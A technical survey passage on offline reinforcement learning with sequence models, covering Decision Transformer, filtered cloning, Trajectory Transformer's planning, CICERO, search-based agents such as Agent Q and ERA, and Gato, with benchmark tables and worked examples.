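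Stitching would be unnecessary with unlimited recordings of a single demonstrator that looked only at the current state, because every combination of its actions would appear in some episode. But some combinations can take a long time to appear. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task that begins with a fork. On the good branch, the right action gives 1 point per step, but the demonstrator chooses it only 10% of the time. On the poor branch, the right action gives half a point per step, and the demonstrator chooses it 50% of the time. After a wrong action on either branch, the agent gets no more points.

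Suppose the developer asks for 5 points. The poor branch requires ten right choices in a row, which the demonstrator makes about once in 1,000 attempts. The good branch requires only five, but the demonstrator makes those only once in 100,000 attempts. A request for 5 points therefore sends the agent down the poor branch. Only a request for more than $H/2$ points rules out the poor branch, which cannot yield that much. The demonstrator reaches such a return in at most one episode in $10^{H/2}$, or one in ten billion for a 20-step episode.

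Q-learning does not need such an episode. The rewarded action on the good branch appears in about one recording in twenty, so a few hundred recordings include every kind of move, and dynamic programming can compute the value of repeating the right one.

The problem also appeared in a less artificial setting, the point simulation, where Brandfonbrener and colleagues placed the goal inside a ring in which the agent lost a point per step and recorded 100 random walks. Walks that reached the goal usually spent more time in the ring than at the goal, so positive returns were rare or absent. None of the return-conditioned agents learned to achieve a positive return. With a reward that rose smoothly towards the goal, the same agents did well, though not as well as the better of the two dynamic-programming methods.

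Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe deep versions of dynamic programming as often unstable and hard to debug. On a dataset of only 25 human demonstrations with a simulated robot hand, Decision Transformer beat both of the dynamic-programming methods they tried. But dynamic programming did better on most of their benchmark datasets, most clearly in AntMaze, where a good route requires stitching.

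### Repairs that bring the maximizing back

One way to deal with luck is to condition on an average return instead of the return of a single episode. According to Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) in *Dichotomy of Control*, *You Can't Count on Luck* does this by sorting the recorded trajectories into clusters and conditioning on each cluster's average return. A lucky win then counts for no more than the average of its cluster. Yang and colleagues object that the method does not account for randomness in the rewards themselves, and that it blends two quite different behaviours into one policy if their averages happen to agree.

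Their fix replaces the return with a learned code. During training, an encoder compresses the later part of a recorded episode into a code $z$, which is given to the policy as input. A penalty removes from $z$ any information about rewards or next states that the history and current action do not already provide. In the lottery example, the code may record that the robot bought a ticket, but not that the ticket won. A separate network estimates the average return for each code. At run time, the program samples many codes and gives the policy the one with the highest estimate.

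Yang and colleagues prove that, with perfect training, the estimate for a code equals what the policy will earn with it. On the slot machines, with 1,000 recorded plays, their method came close to the best possible score, while return conditioning and cloning the winners both showed no preference between the machines. On an icy grid where the agent often slips sideways, their method did better than Decision Transformer when the recordings were poor, but the methods performed about equally when the recordings were better.

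The repaired system is much closer to a reward maximizer than Decision Transformer. It predicts the average return of several courses of action and takes the one with the highest prediction, but it chooses only once per episode, and only among behaviours in the data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it still cannot stitch.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, tackle stitching by dropping the consistent target. At each step, their program requests the highest return-to-go that any recorded episode achieved from the current state. Imagine that recording A had broken off when the robot got back to square 1. The best label on square 1 would then be −2, for going right. On square 2 the program would switch to the best label there, which is 9, and the robot would continue to the desk. (This leaves out the step number, which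 the method also takes into account.)

This does not work with the full recording A, because the best label on square 1 is then 1, for going left, so the robot goes left and never reaches square 2. Liu and colleagues show that a version that looks several steps ahead can find the best policy the data support. That version performs much of the same computation as dynamic programming.

They also prove that their basic method never does worse than a consistent target. The theorem as printed does not require a deterministic environment, but the lottery ticket appears to be a counterexample. The highest recorded return is 1, so the program would request 1 and buy the ticket, while a fixed request for 0.9 earns nine times as much on average. The theorem is best read as applying to deterministic environments.

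In their benchmark results, Decision Transformer's scores on the nine D4RL datasets of running and hopping robots add up to 672.6. Adding the new targets raises the total to 688, a gain of less than two points per dataset. A version that also uses learned Q-values reaches about 764, and an earlier hybrid of Decision Transformer and Q-learning reaches 808. Most of the improvement on these robots came with value estimates, which Decision Transformer was designed to avoid.

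Stitching may not require dynamic programming, though. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) tested temporal-difference methods, the family that includes Q-learning, on goal-reaching tasks. These methods had an advantage when a task required exact stitching, but the advantage shrank as tasks became more complex, and larger networks improved stitching even without temporal-difference learning. The paper used a small, controlled environment and only a few algorithms, so the result may not carry over to robots. *NEEDLEWORK* (2026) instead rewrites robot recordings before training, for example by connecting a state from a failed attempt to a successful continuation, and then applies standard imitation learning to the result. The paper reports that more attempts succeed within a fixed time limit.

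### Decision Transformer against filtered cloning

When an episode earns 1 for success at the end and 0 otherwise, the reweighting formula confirms that the requested return acts purely as a filter. The policy conditioned on a return of 1 is $P_\mu(a\mid s,\text{success})$, which is also what cloning only the successful episodes fits. With unlimited data the two methods learn the same policy, and any difference between them in practice comes from the network or from what it learns from the failures.

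For a while, the evidence seemed to favour Decision Transformer on such tasks. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2024) compared it with plain cloning and CQL, sometimes giving each method only the best or the worst part of a dataset. Decision Transformer needed more data than CQL but was more robust, and it was substantially better than either method when rewards were sparse and the data were poor. CQL did best when the data were poor and there was a lot of randomness, as the slot machines would suggest. Decision Transformer and plain cloning were preferable for long tasks and for human demonstrations.

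Filtered cloning was missing from that comparison. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, added it and otherwise kept closely to the earlier set-up. They moved all the reward in the nine D4RL datasets to the last step of each episode, kept the top 10% of episodes, and cloned them with a small feedforward network. They also trained a Decision Transformer on the same top 10%. The scores are averages over five training runs:

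| Dataset | Decision Transformer | Filtered cloning | Decision Transformer, filtered data | CQL | Cloning, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 63.1 | 60.8 | 60.2 | 43.9 | 53.9 |
| Medium-replay | 58.8 | 69.4 | 60.5 | 49.0 | 14.6 |
| Medium-expert | 104.3 | 104.6 | 98.0 | 29.4 | 47.7 |
| All nine | 75.39 | 78.22 | 72.90 | 40.78 | 38.74 |

Filtered cloning won on seven of the nine datasets, with about half as many parameters and a third of the training time. But nearly all of its lead in the average comes from the replay data for the hopping robot, where it scored 93.5 and Decision Transformer scored 71.6. Over the other eight datasets, its average lead is less than half a point, and one of the seven wins is by 0.09. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) reports that published offline scores often depend on how many trial runs a team used to tune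 its settings, which is another reason not to read much into small gaps. The results are better evidence of a tie than of a win for filtered cloning. Even a tie raises doubt about how much Decision Transformer gains from its return input, history and attention, since filtered cloning has none of them.

Omori and colleagues found a similar result on two tasks with a simulated robot arm, where filtered cloning succeeded in 89% of attempts and Decision Transformer in 86%. They followed the earlier study in giving the transformer a context of a single step on these tasks, so it had no history to use.

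Decision Transformer seems to learn something from poor episodes, because its average dropped when Omori and colleagues removed them from the data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues had predicted this benefit on theoretical grounds. In their analysis, it should be largest when good episodes are rare and bad ones are still informative, which fits the Breakout scores in Chen and colleagues' Atari experiments.

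The 2025 test did not include Atari. Omori and colleagues used what they call raw-state tasks, where the network receives a short list of numbers, such as joint positions, rather than images. Their transformer had three layers and about a million parameters. The extra data could well matter more with screen images, long histories or much larger models, but their experiments don't settle this.

Later comparisons have not settled the matter. In *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Caunhye and Jeewa (2025) trained agents to control a simulated four-legged robot. On mixed medium and expert data with sparse rewards, Decision Transformer scored 120.6, against 103.4 for CQL and 86.0 for another value-based method. The sparse reward was 1 for the top quarter of episodes and 0 for the rest, so the label already picked out the best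 episodes. The study did not include the obvious baseline of cloning that top quarter. With the original, detailed rewards on the same data, Decision Transformer scored only 90.2. For this robot, a top-quarter label was more useful than the exact return, as one would expect if the return input works mainly as a filter.

*Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) passes only observations and actions through the transformer and uses the return-to-go separately to guide the prediction. The paper reports better D4RL scores than the original Decision Transformer and its variants, and scores competitive with other offline methods. No new direct comparison between Decision Transformer and filtered cloning seems to have appeared in 2026, so the near-tie on sparse rewards and small models still stands.

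## Trajectory Transformer: search over a learned sequence model

*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* describes Trajectory Transformer, which Michael Janner, Qiyang Li and Sergey Levine developed at about the same time as Decision Transformer. A network predicts how an episode might continue, and a search program uses it to generate many continuations and acts on the one with the highest predicted reward. The network and search together are therefore a reward maximizer, whereas Decision Transformer predicts one action to match its target return without comparing alternatives.

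### One token for every number

Trajectory Transformer splits states and actions into their separate numbers, assigns each number to one of 100 bins, and predicts them all in order. A step with $N$ numbers in the state and $M$ in the action takes $N+M+1$ tokens, the last one for the reward. The simulated hopping robot in D4RL has 11 numbers in its state (its height, angles and speeds) and 3 in its action (one torque per joint), so each step takes 15 tokens. Planning adds a token for the return-to-go, making 16. Decision Transformer, which reads each state as a single vector and predicts only the actions, uses three tokens per step.

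Training raises the log-probability of the recorded tokens,

$$\sum_{t}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(s_t^i\mid s_t^{<i},\tau_{<t})+\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log P(a_t^j\mid a_t^{<j},s_t,\tau_{<t})+\log P(r_t\mid a_t,s_t,\tau_{<t})\Big)$$

where $\tau_{<t}$ is everything before step $t$. The first term teaches the network how the environment responds, the second is behaviour cloning, and the third teaches it to predict reward. Since the network predicts each number after reading the earlier ones, it can keep them consistent. A network that predicted every number separately might combine a bent knee with the foot position of a straight leg.

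Janner, Li and Levine tried two kinds of bin. Uniform bins have equal widths, which preserves distances, but a few extreme values can stretch the range until most of the data falls into a handful of bins. Quantile bins each hold the same number of data points, so they are narrower where the data is dense. The choice made little difference on eight of the nine D4RL datasets for running and hopping robots. On the ninth, a mix of medium and expert data from a two-legged runner with a wide range of speeds, quantile bins scored 95.0. Uniform bins scored 40.8 because they were too coarse to reproduce the expert's exact movements.

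Predicting so many tokens is worthwhile only if the predictions stay accurate over many steps. On a simulated humanoid, predictions from an ensemble of conventional one-step networks became inaccurate after a few dozen steps, because each built on the errors of the last. Janner, Li and Levine could not tell the transformer's 100-step predictions from real episodes by eye. A version that saw only one past step did about as well, so they credit the architecture and predicting one number at a time, rather than the longer history. The history did help when they hid each number in the state with 50% probability.

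### From imitation to planning

*Beam search* is a standard way to get a likely sentence out of a language model. It extends the current sequence by every possible next token, keeps the $B$ most probable results, extends each of those, and so on up to a chosen length. With $B=1$, it takes the most probable token each time and can miss a sequence that begins with an unlikely token but is more probable as a whole.

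With unmodified beam search, Trajectory Transformer imitates the behavior in its training data. The search finds a probable continuation of the episode, the agent takes the first action, and the search starts again from the resulting state. When trained on expert recordings, this imitator scored slightly above expert level on two of the robots. The same network can also predict a route to a desired final state if that state is placed at the front of the sequence. In a grid world with rooms and doors, this version reached 94% of the goals on maps it had not seen in training, without using any reward.

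Janner, Li and Levine turned the search into a planner by ranking plans by predicted reward instead of probability. A plan's score is the sum of its predicted rewards plus the predicted return-to-go after its last step. The network predicts a reward only at the end of each step, so the program cannot rank partial steps by reward. It therefore uses the model's probabilities to generate complete steps, then keeps the sequences of steps with the highest scores.

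Suppose the robots recorded in the corridor go left from square 1 in 70% of cases and right from square 2 in 60%. Looking up to two moves ahead from square 1, a well-trained network proposes three plans:

| Plan | Probability | Predicted rewards | Return-to-go afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, to square 0 | 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| right, right, to the desk | 0.18 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| right, left, back to square 1 | 0.12 | −2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

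The best plan is to go left if plans are ranked by probability, but to go right if they are ranked by score. The network and its predictions are the same in both cases.

The return-to-go matters when a plan stops short of the goal. In a one-move plan, going left earns 1 point and going right earns −1, so a planner that counted only rewards would go left. But the recorded robots collected an average of 5.9 points from square 2, and adding that average raises the score for going right to 4.9.

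The estimate of 5.9 is too low for the planner, which would go straight to the desk and collect 9. The network predicts what the recorded robots earned, and they often turned back. This estimate is crude but easy to learn because it doesn't require maximizing over untried actions, which causes trouble in offline Q-learning. The search makes up for some of the pessimism within the steps it looks ahead.

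### Running robots and mazes

With quantile bins, Trajectory Transformer averaged 78.9 on the nine D4RL datasets, compared with 77.6 for CQL and 74.7 for Decision Transformer. The lead over CQL is too small to mean much. Most of the lead over Decision Transformer comes from the replay data, where Trajectory Transformer averaged 72.0 and Decision Transformer 62.0. On the medium data, Trajectory Transformer averaged 62.3 and plain cloning 61.4. Search, like return conditioning, added almost nothing there, probably because the recordings came from a single policy and contained few different behaviors to choose from.

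The planner is also slow. At the default settings, it keeps 256 plans of 15 steps each. For the hopping robot, it must predict more than 61,000 tokens to choose one action. This could take several seconds, which is too long for controlling most real machines.

AntMaze is a harder test. A simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze, and the only reward is at the goal. The recordings lack complete demonstrations of the required routes, so the agent has to stitch. Here the network's own return-to-go predictions carried too little information to guide the search, and Janner, Li and Levine replaced them with Q-values from implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline method that uses dynamic programming. The scores are percentages of successful attempts:

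| Maze | Cloning | Decision Transformer | IQL | Trajectory Transformer with IQL's Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 54.6 | 59.2 | 87.5 | 100.0 |
| Medium, two datasets | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.6 | 96.7 |
| Large, two datasets | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.6 | 63.4 |
| All five datasets | 10.9 | 11.8 | 63.2 | 84.0 |

The last two columns use the same source of Q-values, so the extra 21 points come from how the planner uses them. IQL extracts a policy from its Q-values, while the planner uses them only to rank plans that are likely under the sequence model. Janner, Li and Levine think this makes the planner less sensitive to errors in the values. The large-maze results are rough, with 15 runs per dataset and standard errors of about 12 points. Stitching still depends heavily on dynamic programming.

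### Why the search does not just exploit the model's errors

A planner that maximizes predicted reward could fail as offline Q-learning can, choosing the untried staircase because its predicted reward is inflated. Janner, Li and Levine compare maximizing reward under a learned model to looking for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a classifier.

Trajectory Transformer limits the problem by using the same network to generate candidate plans and evaluate them. Because that network has also learned what the recorded robots did, it gives the stairs a probability near zero. For each number in an action, the program samples only from the 20 most likely of the 100 bins. If no candidate plan includes the stairs, an inflated prediction for them does no harm.

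This protection weakens as the search widens. In a simplified case where plans are sampled independently, a plan with a 1 in 1,000 chance under the model appears among 10 samples about 1% of the time and among 256 samples about 23% of the time. A wider search also tends to select plans whose predicted returns are more inflated. If all the plans are equally good and their predicted returns have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the plan with the highest predicted return is overrated by about 1.5 points on average when chosen from 10 plans, and by about 2.8 when chosen from 256. In the limit, the planner would choose the plan with the highest predicted reward among all those the cutoff allows, however rare that plan was in the data.

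The paper has no experiment with very wide beams, so it is unclear how quickly the scores would fall with thousands of plans. It reports that a narrower beam and a shorter horizon often worked equally well, so 256 plans were more than necessary for many tasks.

The search could also favor plans that succeed only by luck. If it sampled the outcomes of actions as well as the actions themselves, a wide beam would contain some plans in which the lottery ticket that misled return conditioning wins, and those plans would rank first. Trajectory Transformer instead takes the most likely next observation, so a ticket that wins 10% of the time loses in every plan, provided the observation shows the result of the draw. But the planner will also turn down gambles that usually lose, even when they pay enough to be worth taking.

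In *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control*, Janner (2023) concluded that the search algorithms used with such sequence models limited them, even though their predictions were accurate. His later system, Diffuser, generates all the steps of a plan together by gradually removing noise, and an optional guide function steers the plan towards high reward as it forms. Sampling and planning become almost the same operation, so there is no longer a separate ranking step where an observer could see the system maximizing reward.

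### CICERO: a planner tied to human play

Trajectory Transformer stays near its data because its predictions are unreliable elsewhere. Meta's CICERO, from 2022, stayed near human play for a different reason. It played Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which the players negotiate in private messages and then all move at once. Winning requires allies, and human allies need to understand a player's moves, so a plan that works against copies of the program can fail with people.

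CICERO's planner therefore gives each player $i$ an objective with two parts:

$$U_i=u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected score, which depends on the policies of all the players. The anchor policy $\tau_i$ comes from a model trained to imitate human players, given the board and the conversation so far. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the planned policy departs from the anchor, and $\lambda$ sets the price of departing. If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy is

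$$\pi_i(a)\propto\tau_i(a)\,e^{u_i(a)/\lambda}$$

which has the same exponential form as the preference for high returns that Kumar and colleagues derived. Suppose people choose one move 60% of the time and its expected score is 0.2, while they choose another 1% of the time and its expected score is 0.5. With $\lambda=0.1$, the usual move remains three times as likely as the rare one. With $\lambda=0.05$, the rare move becomes almost seven times as likely as the usual one.

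CICERO's search maximizes expected score minus a penalty for unusual play. It uses the same formula to predict the other players' moves, so it doesn't assume that they will play like machines. A language model then writes messages to fit the planned moves. In 40 online games, CICERO scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Its estimates of expected score came from reinforcement learning through self-play, so the search was not its only departure from imitation.

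### Board games and web pages

In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) removed the dependence on human play. They trained a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters on text records of chess and three other games. Given a position and a move, it can write out the next position. It can also list the legal moves and predict the chance of winning for each, which in chess it learned from the evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional chess program.

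The search is *Monte Carlo tree search*, which gradually builds a tree of possible moves. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves that look strong or that the search has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, the program gets a value for that position and updates the average values of the moves that led there. The transformer supplies the positions, legal moves and values, so the search needs no separate game program. If the transformer's output violates the required format, the program gives that branch a value of minus infinity so that the search avoids it.

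This search maximizes the predicted chance of winning. The table gives the chess ratings within the researchers' own tournament:

| Simulations per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No search | 1367 |
| 100 | 1435 |
| 250 | 1542 |
| 500 | 1592 |
| 1,000 | 1633 |
| 2,000 | 1707 |

A lead of 340 Elo points corresponds to scoring about 88% against the weaker player. Schultz and colleagues also convert the top rating to 3209 on an external scale, but warn that this figure is not accurate because the searching agents could not play at the speed the scale is based on.

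Widening the search kept helping here, with no sign that it was exploiting the model's errors. Chess suits a learned model well because the game has no chance element and Stockfish can label as many training positions as the researchers want. Schultz and colleagues consider designing a good value function for open-ended conversation an unsolved problem.

In a second version, the transformer learns from search trees written out as text. It then writes out several lines of play, evaluates them and picks a move in a single response, without an outside search program. It also played better when it had room for a larger tree.

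A board-game program can try moves in its head, so to speak, but Agent Q searches by acting on web pages. In the system by Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Q*, a language model proposes several actions on each page and ranks them by how useful they seem for the user's task. The agent tries one, carries on to the end of the task, and receives 1 for success or 0 for failure. It chooses where to explore next with

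$$a^*=\arg\max_a\left[Q(h,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{1+N(h')}}\right]$$

where $h$ is the current page with the agent's history and $h'$ is the page that action $a$ leads to. $Q$ is the average success after the action, and $N$ counts visits. The second term is a bonus for pages that the agent has seldom visited. The search maximizes the rate of task success, with the model's own ranking as a guide.

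In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent had to find an exact product. Search raised an existing model's success rate from 28.6% to 48.4%, close to the human average of 50.0%. Also training the model on the results of this search raised the rate to 50.5%. Putta and colleagues describe the search as using the success signal while it runs. If it also did so in the tests, the agent had several attempts at each task and learned which had worked, so the comparison with people is somewhat unfair.

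On the restaurant-booking site OpenTable, a Llama 3 model succeeded 18.6% of the time before training, 81.7% after it, and 95.4% with search added. GPT-4-V, a model that can read screenshots, judged whether each booking was correct. That judgment was the reward, so the reward could be wrong if GPT-4-V made a mistake.

Unlike searching in a model, searching on live sites also requires the agent to be able to undo its actions, and many can't be undone. Putta and colleagues mention bank transfers as an example of where an exploring agent could do harm.

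### Programs and proofs

The strongest recent results come from tasks where a computer can check candidate solutions. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes ERA, a Google system in which a language model rewrites scientific programs. ERA runs each new program, scores it, and adds it to a tree. It then picks a program to revise, favouring those that score highly and those it has seldom revised. Every earlier version remains available, so the search can go back when a line of revisions stops improving.

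ERA maximizes a measured score instead of a predicted one. One task was to combine gene-activity data from different laboratories while removing the differences the laboratories had introduced. Of the 87 methods ERA produced, 40 beat every published method on a public leaderboard. The best scored 14% higher than the best published method. An important part of it, a combination of two existing techniques, first appeared in attempt 429. In a retrospective test on US COVID-19 hospitalizations, ERA's forecasts had an average error score of 26, compared with 29 for the official combined forecast.

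Measuring a program's score rules out errors in predicting it, but the program can still overfit the data used to score it. For the gene-activity task, Aygün and colleagues ran the search on one dataset and reported results on others, which makes the 40 successes more convincing. They also compared ERA's tree search with taking the best of 1,000 independent attempts, using five language models on two tasks. Tree search did better in nine of the ten comparisons, though some margins were within the usual variation between runs. The comparison used the same validation scores that guided the search, so it shows that tree search is better at raising those scores but is weaker evidence about performance on new data.

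ERA's scores levelled off after 300 to 1,000 programs. The search could rank the language model's proposals, but it needed better ones to improve further. *Idea Search* (2026) reports a similar plateau on the gene-activity task and got past it by giving the model a changing bank of ideas from expert methods.

Mathematical proofs are checked more strictly. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software verifies every step. It solved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 open conjectures about integer sequences. Other language models rate unfinished proofs for plausibility and novelty, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus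 solves decades-old math problems*. An inaccurate rating can waste money, but it can't cause a faulty proof to be accepted, because Lean checks the final proof.

A much simpler agent, without the elaborate search, also solved all nine Erdős problems when the researchers tried it afterwards, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones. This agent alternates between writing a proof and reading Lean's error messages. According to The Decoder, the researchers see a shift towards such simple loops as language models improve.

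Results from OpenAI suggest the same. In August 2026 the company announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten major open problems in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reports that two other models, Sol and Fable, have since proved one of the ten results in ordinary chat windows. He also cautions that a Lean proof establishes only the formal statement, which may differ from the claim people care about. In a chat window, no outside program ranks the model's ideas by an explicit score, so it is much harder to tell what, if anything, the model is maximizing.

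## Gato: one transformer imitating hundreds of trained agents

Gato, which DeepMind presented in May 2022, is a single transformer that copies recordings from hundreds of tasks. At run time it carries out whatever action it predicts, without using a search or a requested return. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) count 604 tasks in *A Generalist Agent*. In 596 of them an agent controls something, such as a game character or a robot arm, and the other eight are datasets of text and images. Gato uses the same 1.2 billion weights for every task, whereas Decision Transformer and Trajectory Transformer needed a separately trained network for each game or robot.

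Many of the tasks are similar. Of the control tasks, 254 are levels of one 3D environment called DM Lab, and 110 are versions of a few dozen physics exercises. The rest are varied, and include Atari games, box-pushing puzzles and stacking blocks with a real robot arm.

### Words, buttons and torques in one sequence

Gato encodes text as word pieces numbered from 0 to 31,999 and button presses as numbers from 0 to 1,023. Because the two ranges overlap, the network has to infer from context whether 17 stands for a word piece or a button press.

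Continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, lie between −1 and 1. Reed and colleagues divide this range into 1,024 equal bins and add 32,000 to the bin number, which keeps these tokens apart from the text. For an action of 0.25 this gives

$$\frac{0.25+1}{2}\times 1024=640,\qquad 640+32000=32640$$

When Gato outputs token 32640, the program reverses the calculation and applies a torque of about 0.25. Each bin is 0.002 wide, so rounding loses little precision.

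Sensor readings can be much larger than 1, so they first go through a logarithmic formula that turns a reading of 1 into 0.45 and a reading of 10 into 0.68. Gato cuts images into 16-by-16-pixel squares, and a small network converts each square into a vector. These squares have no token numbers, so Gato can read images but cannot produce them.

Each time step consists of the observations, a separator and the action. The training loss is

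$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{l} m_l\,\log p_\theta(s_l\mid s_1,\dots,s_{l-1})$$

where $m_l$ is 1 if token $s_l$ is text or part of an action, and 0 otherwise. Gato therefore gets no training in predicting the next screen or sensor reading, and it can't play out the consequences of an action as Trajectory Transformer does. The sequence contains no rewards either. On the control tasks, this is behaviour cloning with a history.

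Many tasks look the same at the start because they use the same robot and sensors, so Reed and colleagues specify the task by putting a demonstration in front of the sequence. In training, a quarter of the sequences begin with a piece of another episode by the same agent on the same task. Half of these pieces come from the end of the episode, where the goal is often visible. At run time, the developer supplies the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration, which fill Gato's context window. A single image can take more than 100 tokens, so the prompt sometimes covers fewer than ten time steps.

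### Reward in the choice of recordings

Most of the control data came from agents that DeepMind had trained with conventional reinforcement learning. For each Atari game, the team trained an agent for 200 million steps and recorded about 20,000 of its episodes during training. One exception is BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, where a hand-coded program with access to hidden information solved the levels.

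Reed and colleagues then dropped episodes with a return below 80% of the expert return, which they define as the agent's highest average return over a long run of consecutive episodes. If an agent's best 1,000 consecutive episodes averaged 400 points, an episode needed at least 320 points to stay in the data. For the robot arm, they kept only episodes with a successful stack.

This filter apparently removed most of the Atari episodes. The training data contain about 1,240 episodes per standard game, or 6% of the 20,000 recorded. For BabyAI, where the handwritten program always plays well, almost all of the 100,000 episodes per level remain.

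Gato is therefore filtered behaviour cloning on a very large scale, with the data selected for high reward before training began. The prompt shows a successful episode, so it could in principle also select for high reward, but it has little left to exclude because most of the poor play was already gone from the data. Reed and colleagues found that different kinds of prompt led to very similar performance, so the prompt's main use is probably to identify the task.

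Better prediction of the recorded actions also does not always mean higher scores. Reed and colleagues chose not to report Gato's prediction error on unseen data because it did not track Gato's returns on held-out tasks.

### Results on familiar tasks

Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 tasks, on a scale where random actions get 0% and the agent that supplied the data gets 100%. The averages differ widely between domains:

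| Domain | Gato's score (% of expert) |
|---|---|
| BabyAI, instructions in a grid world | 93.2 |
| DM Lab, 3D navigation | 91.4 |
| Meta-World, simulated robot arm | 87.0 |
| Sokoban, box-pushing puzzles | 68.0 |
| DM Control Suite, from joint readings | 63.6 |
| Atari, standard games | 30.9 |
| DM Control Suite, from images | 26.3 |

The Atari score is low partly because the experts were very strong. Gato still matched or beat the average human on 23 of the 51 standard games, and scored more than twice the human average on 11 of those.

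A network of the same size trained only on Atari reached human level on 44 games. On the other seven, the recorded agents had been worse than the average human, so the Atari-only network reached human level on every game where its data contained play of that standard. Learning everything at once evidently made Gato much worse at Atari. The batch size and sampling weights imply that Gato went through its standard Atari data about 40 times, so too little Atari training is an unlikely explanation. Reed and colleagues suspect that Gato's network was too small.

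Gato's designers kept it small so that it could control a real robot arm 20 times a second. Even with the context cut to a single time step, it ran slightly too slowly to reach that rate. Gato stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes about as well as an earlier model trained only for stacking, using filtered behavior cloning.

### New tasks, and a robot that passed its expert

Ideally, Gato would learn a new task from a demonstration in the prompt, but prompting made no significant difference in early tests on new environments. Reed and colleagues attributed this to the short context, so they fine-tuned the network instead, training it further on a small number of demonstrations.

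*A Generalist Agent* tests the effect of pretraining by comparing networks trained on different data on four held-out tasks. The networks had 364 million parameters, to save computing time. On a pole-balancing task and an assembly task with a simulated arm, pretraining on all the data helped most, followed by pretraining on data from the same domain. Pretraining on only text and images made no difference on the first task and hurt performance on the second. It did help on a DM Lab task about collecting apples, perhaps because the scenes look fairly natural, but pretraining on DM Lab data alone already brought the score close to the maximum. On the Atari game Boxing, a network that started from random weights did better than any of the pretrained ones.

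The most striking success was on the real robot. In all of Gato's earlier stacking data, the robot put a red block on a blue one. Reed and colleagues recorded 500 human demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes, and added some simulated ones. After fine-tuning, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts. A behavior-cloning model trained from scratch on the new task succeeded in 0.5% (1 of 200).

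The gap shows that Gato benefited from its earlier training, but not that training on Atari or image captions helped it stack blocks. Its earlier data included hundreds of thousands of stacking episodes. In a related test in simulation, a network pretrained only on stacking adapted better than one pretrained on everything. The simplest explanation is that Gato reused what it had learned from the earlier stacking episodes.

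After fine-tuning, Gato also outperformed the agent that supplied its demonstrations, which was trained in simulation and far from perfect. Gato matched this agent after 10 episodes with the test shapes and did better after 100 to 1,000. With 5,000 episodes, its performance dropped slightly. For these runs, Reed and colleagues no longer kept only the successful stacks and say they conditioned on each episode's return instead. If so, the returns helped Gato distinguish the agent's better attempts from its worse ones. At least some of the fine-tuning scores also come from the best of many checkpoints, which inflates them, so the size of Gato's lead is uncertain.

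### Multi-Game Decision Transformer: inferring what to ask for

At the same time, a Google team trained one transformer with 200 million parameters on 41 Atari games without filtering out the poor episodes (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022, *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*). The 4.1 billion recorded steps came from deep Q-networks at every stage of learning, from beginner to expert.

With such a mixture, the network needs a target return, but a score that is modest in one game may be impossible in another. Xu and Lee (2022) point out in *Training Generalist Agents with Multi-Game Decision Transformers* that setting a sensible target for every game by hand scales badly.

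Lee and colleagues solved this by changing the order of the tokens. Each step now runs observation, return, action, reward, so the network also learns to predict the return from what is on the screen. Before each action, the program samples a target from

$$P(R\mid\text{expert})\;\propto\;P_\theta(R\mid\text{history})\;e^{\,\kappa\,(R-R_{\text{low}})/(R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}})}$$

with $\kappa=10$ and returns between −20 and 100. The first factor is the network's prediction of what the recorded agents went on to score from there. The second is a fixed preference for high scores.

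Chen and colleagues had combined predictions with a preference in much the same way in their shortest-path problem. If the network gives a probability of 50% to a return of 10 and 2% to a return of 70, the preference makes the program about six times as likely to choose 70 as 10. The program thus tends to choose a return that is high for this game but still plausible. It then samples an action given that return and repeats the procedure at the next step.

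This is the same exponential preference that Kumar and colleagues derived in 2019, applied here to the network's own predictions. The network is trained by ordinary prediction, and one line of the program that runs it adds the preference for reward. Lee and colleagues also tried sampling 128 returns from the network and using the highest, which worked about as well. Both versions are closer to a reward maximizer than Gato is, but they compare returns rather than actions and don't separate high scores due to skill from those due to luck. Luck mattered little in these tests because Lee and colleagues switched off the random repetition of button presses that researchers often add to Atari games.

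The model scored 126% of human level, while the recordings it learned from averaged 101%. Both figures average only the middle half of the games, which keeps a few extreme scores from dominating. According to Xu and Lee, the model did almost twice as well as other methods trained on all the games at once. Separate agents trained for each game still did better.

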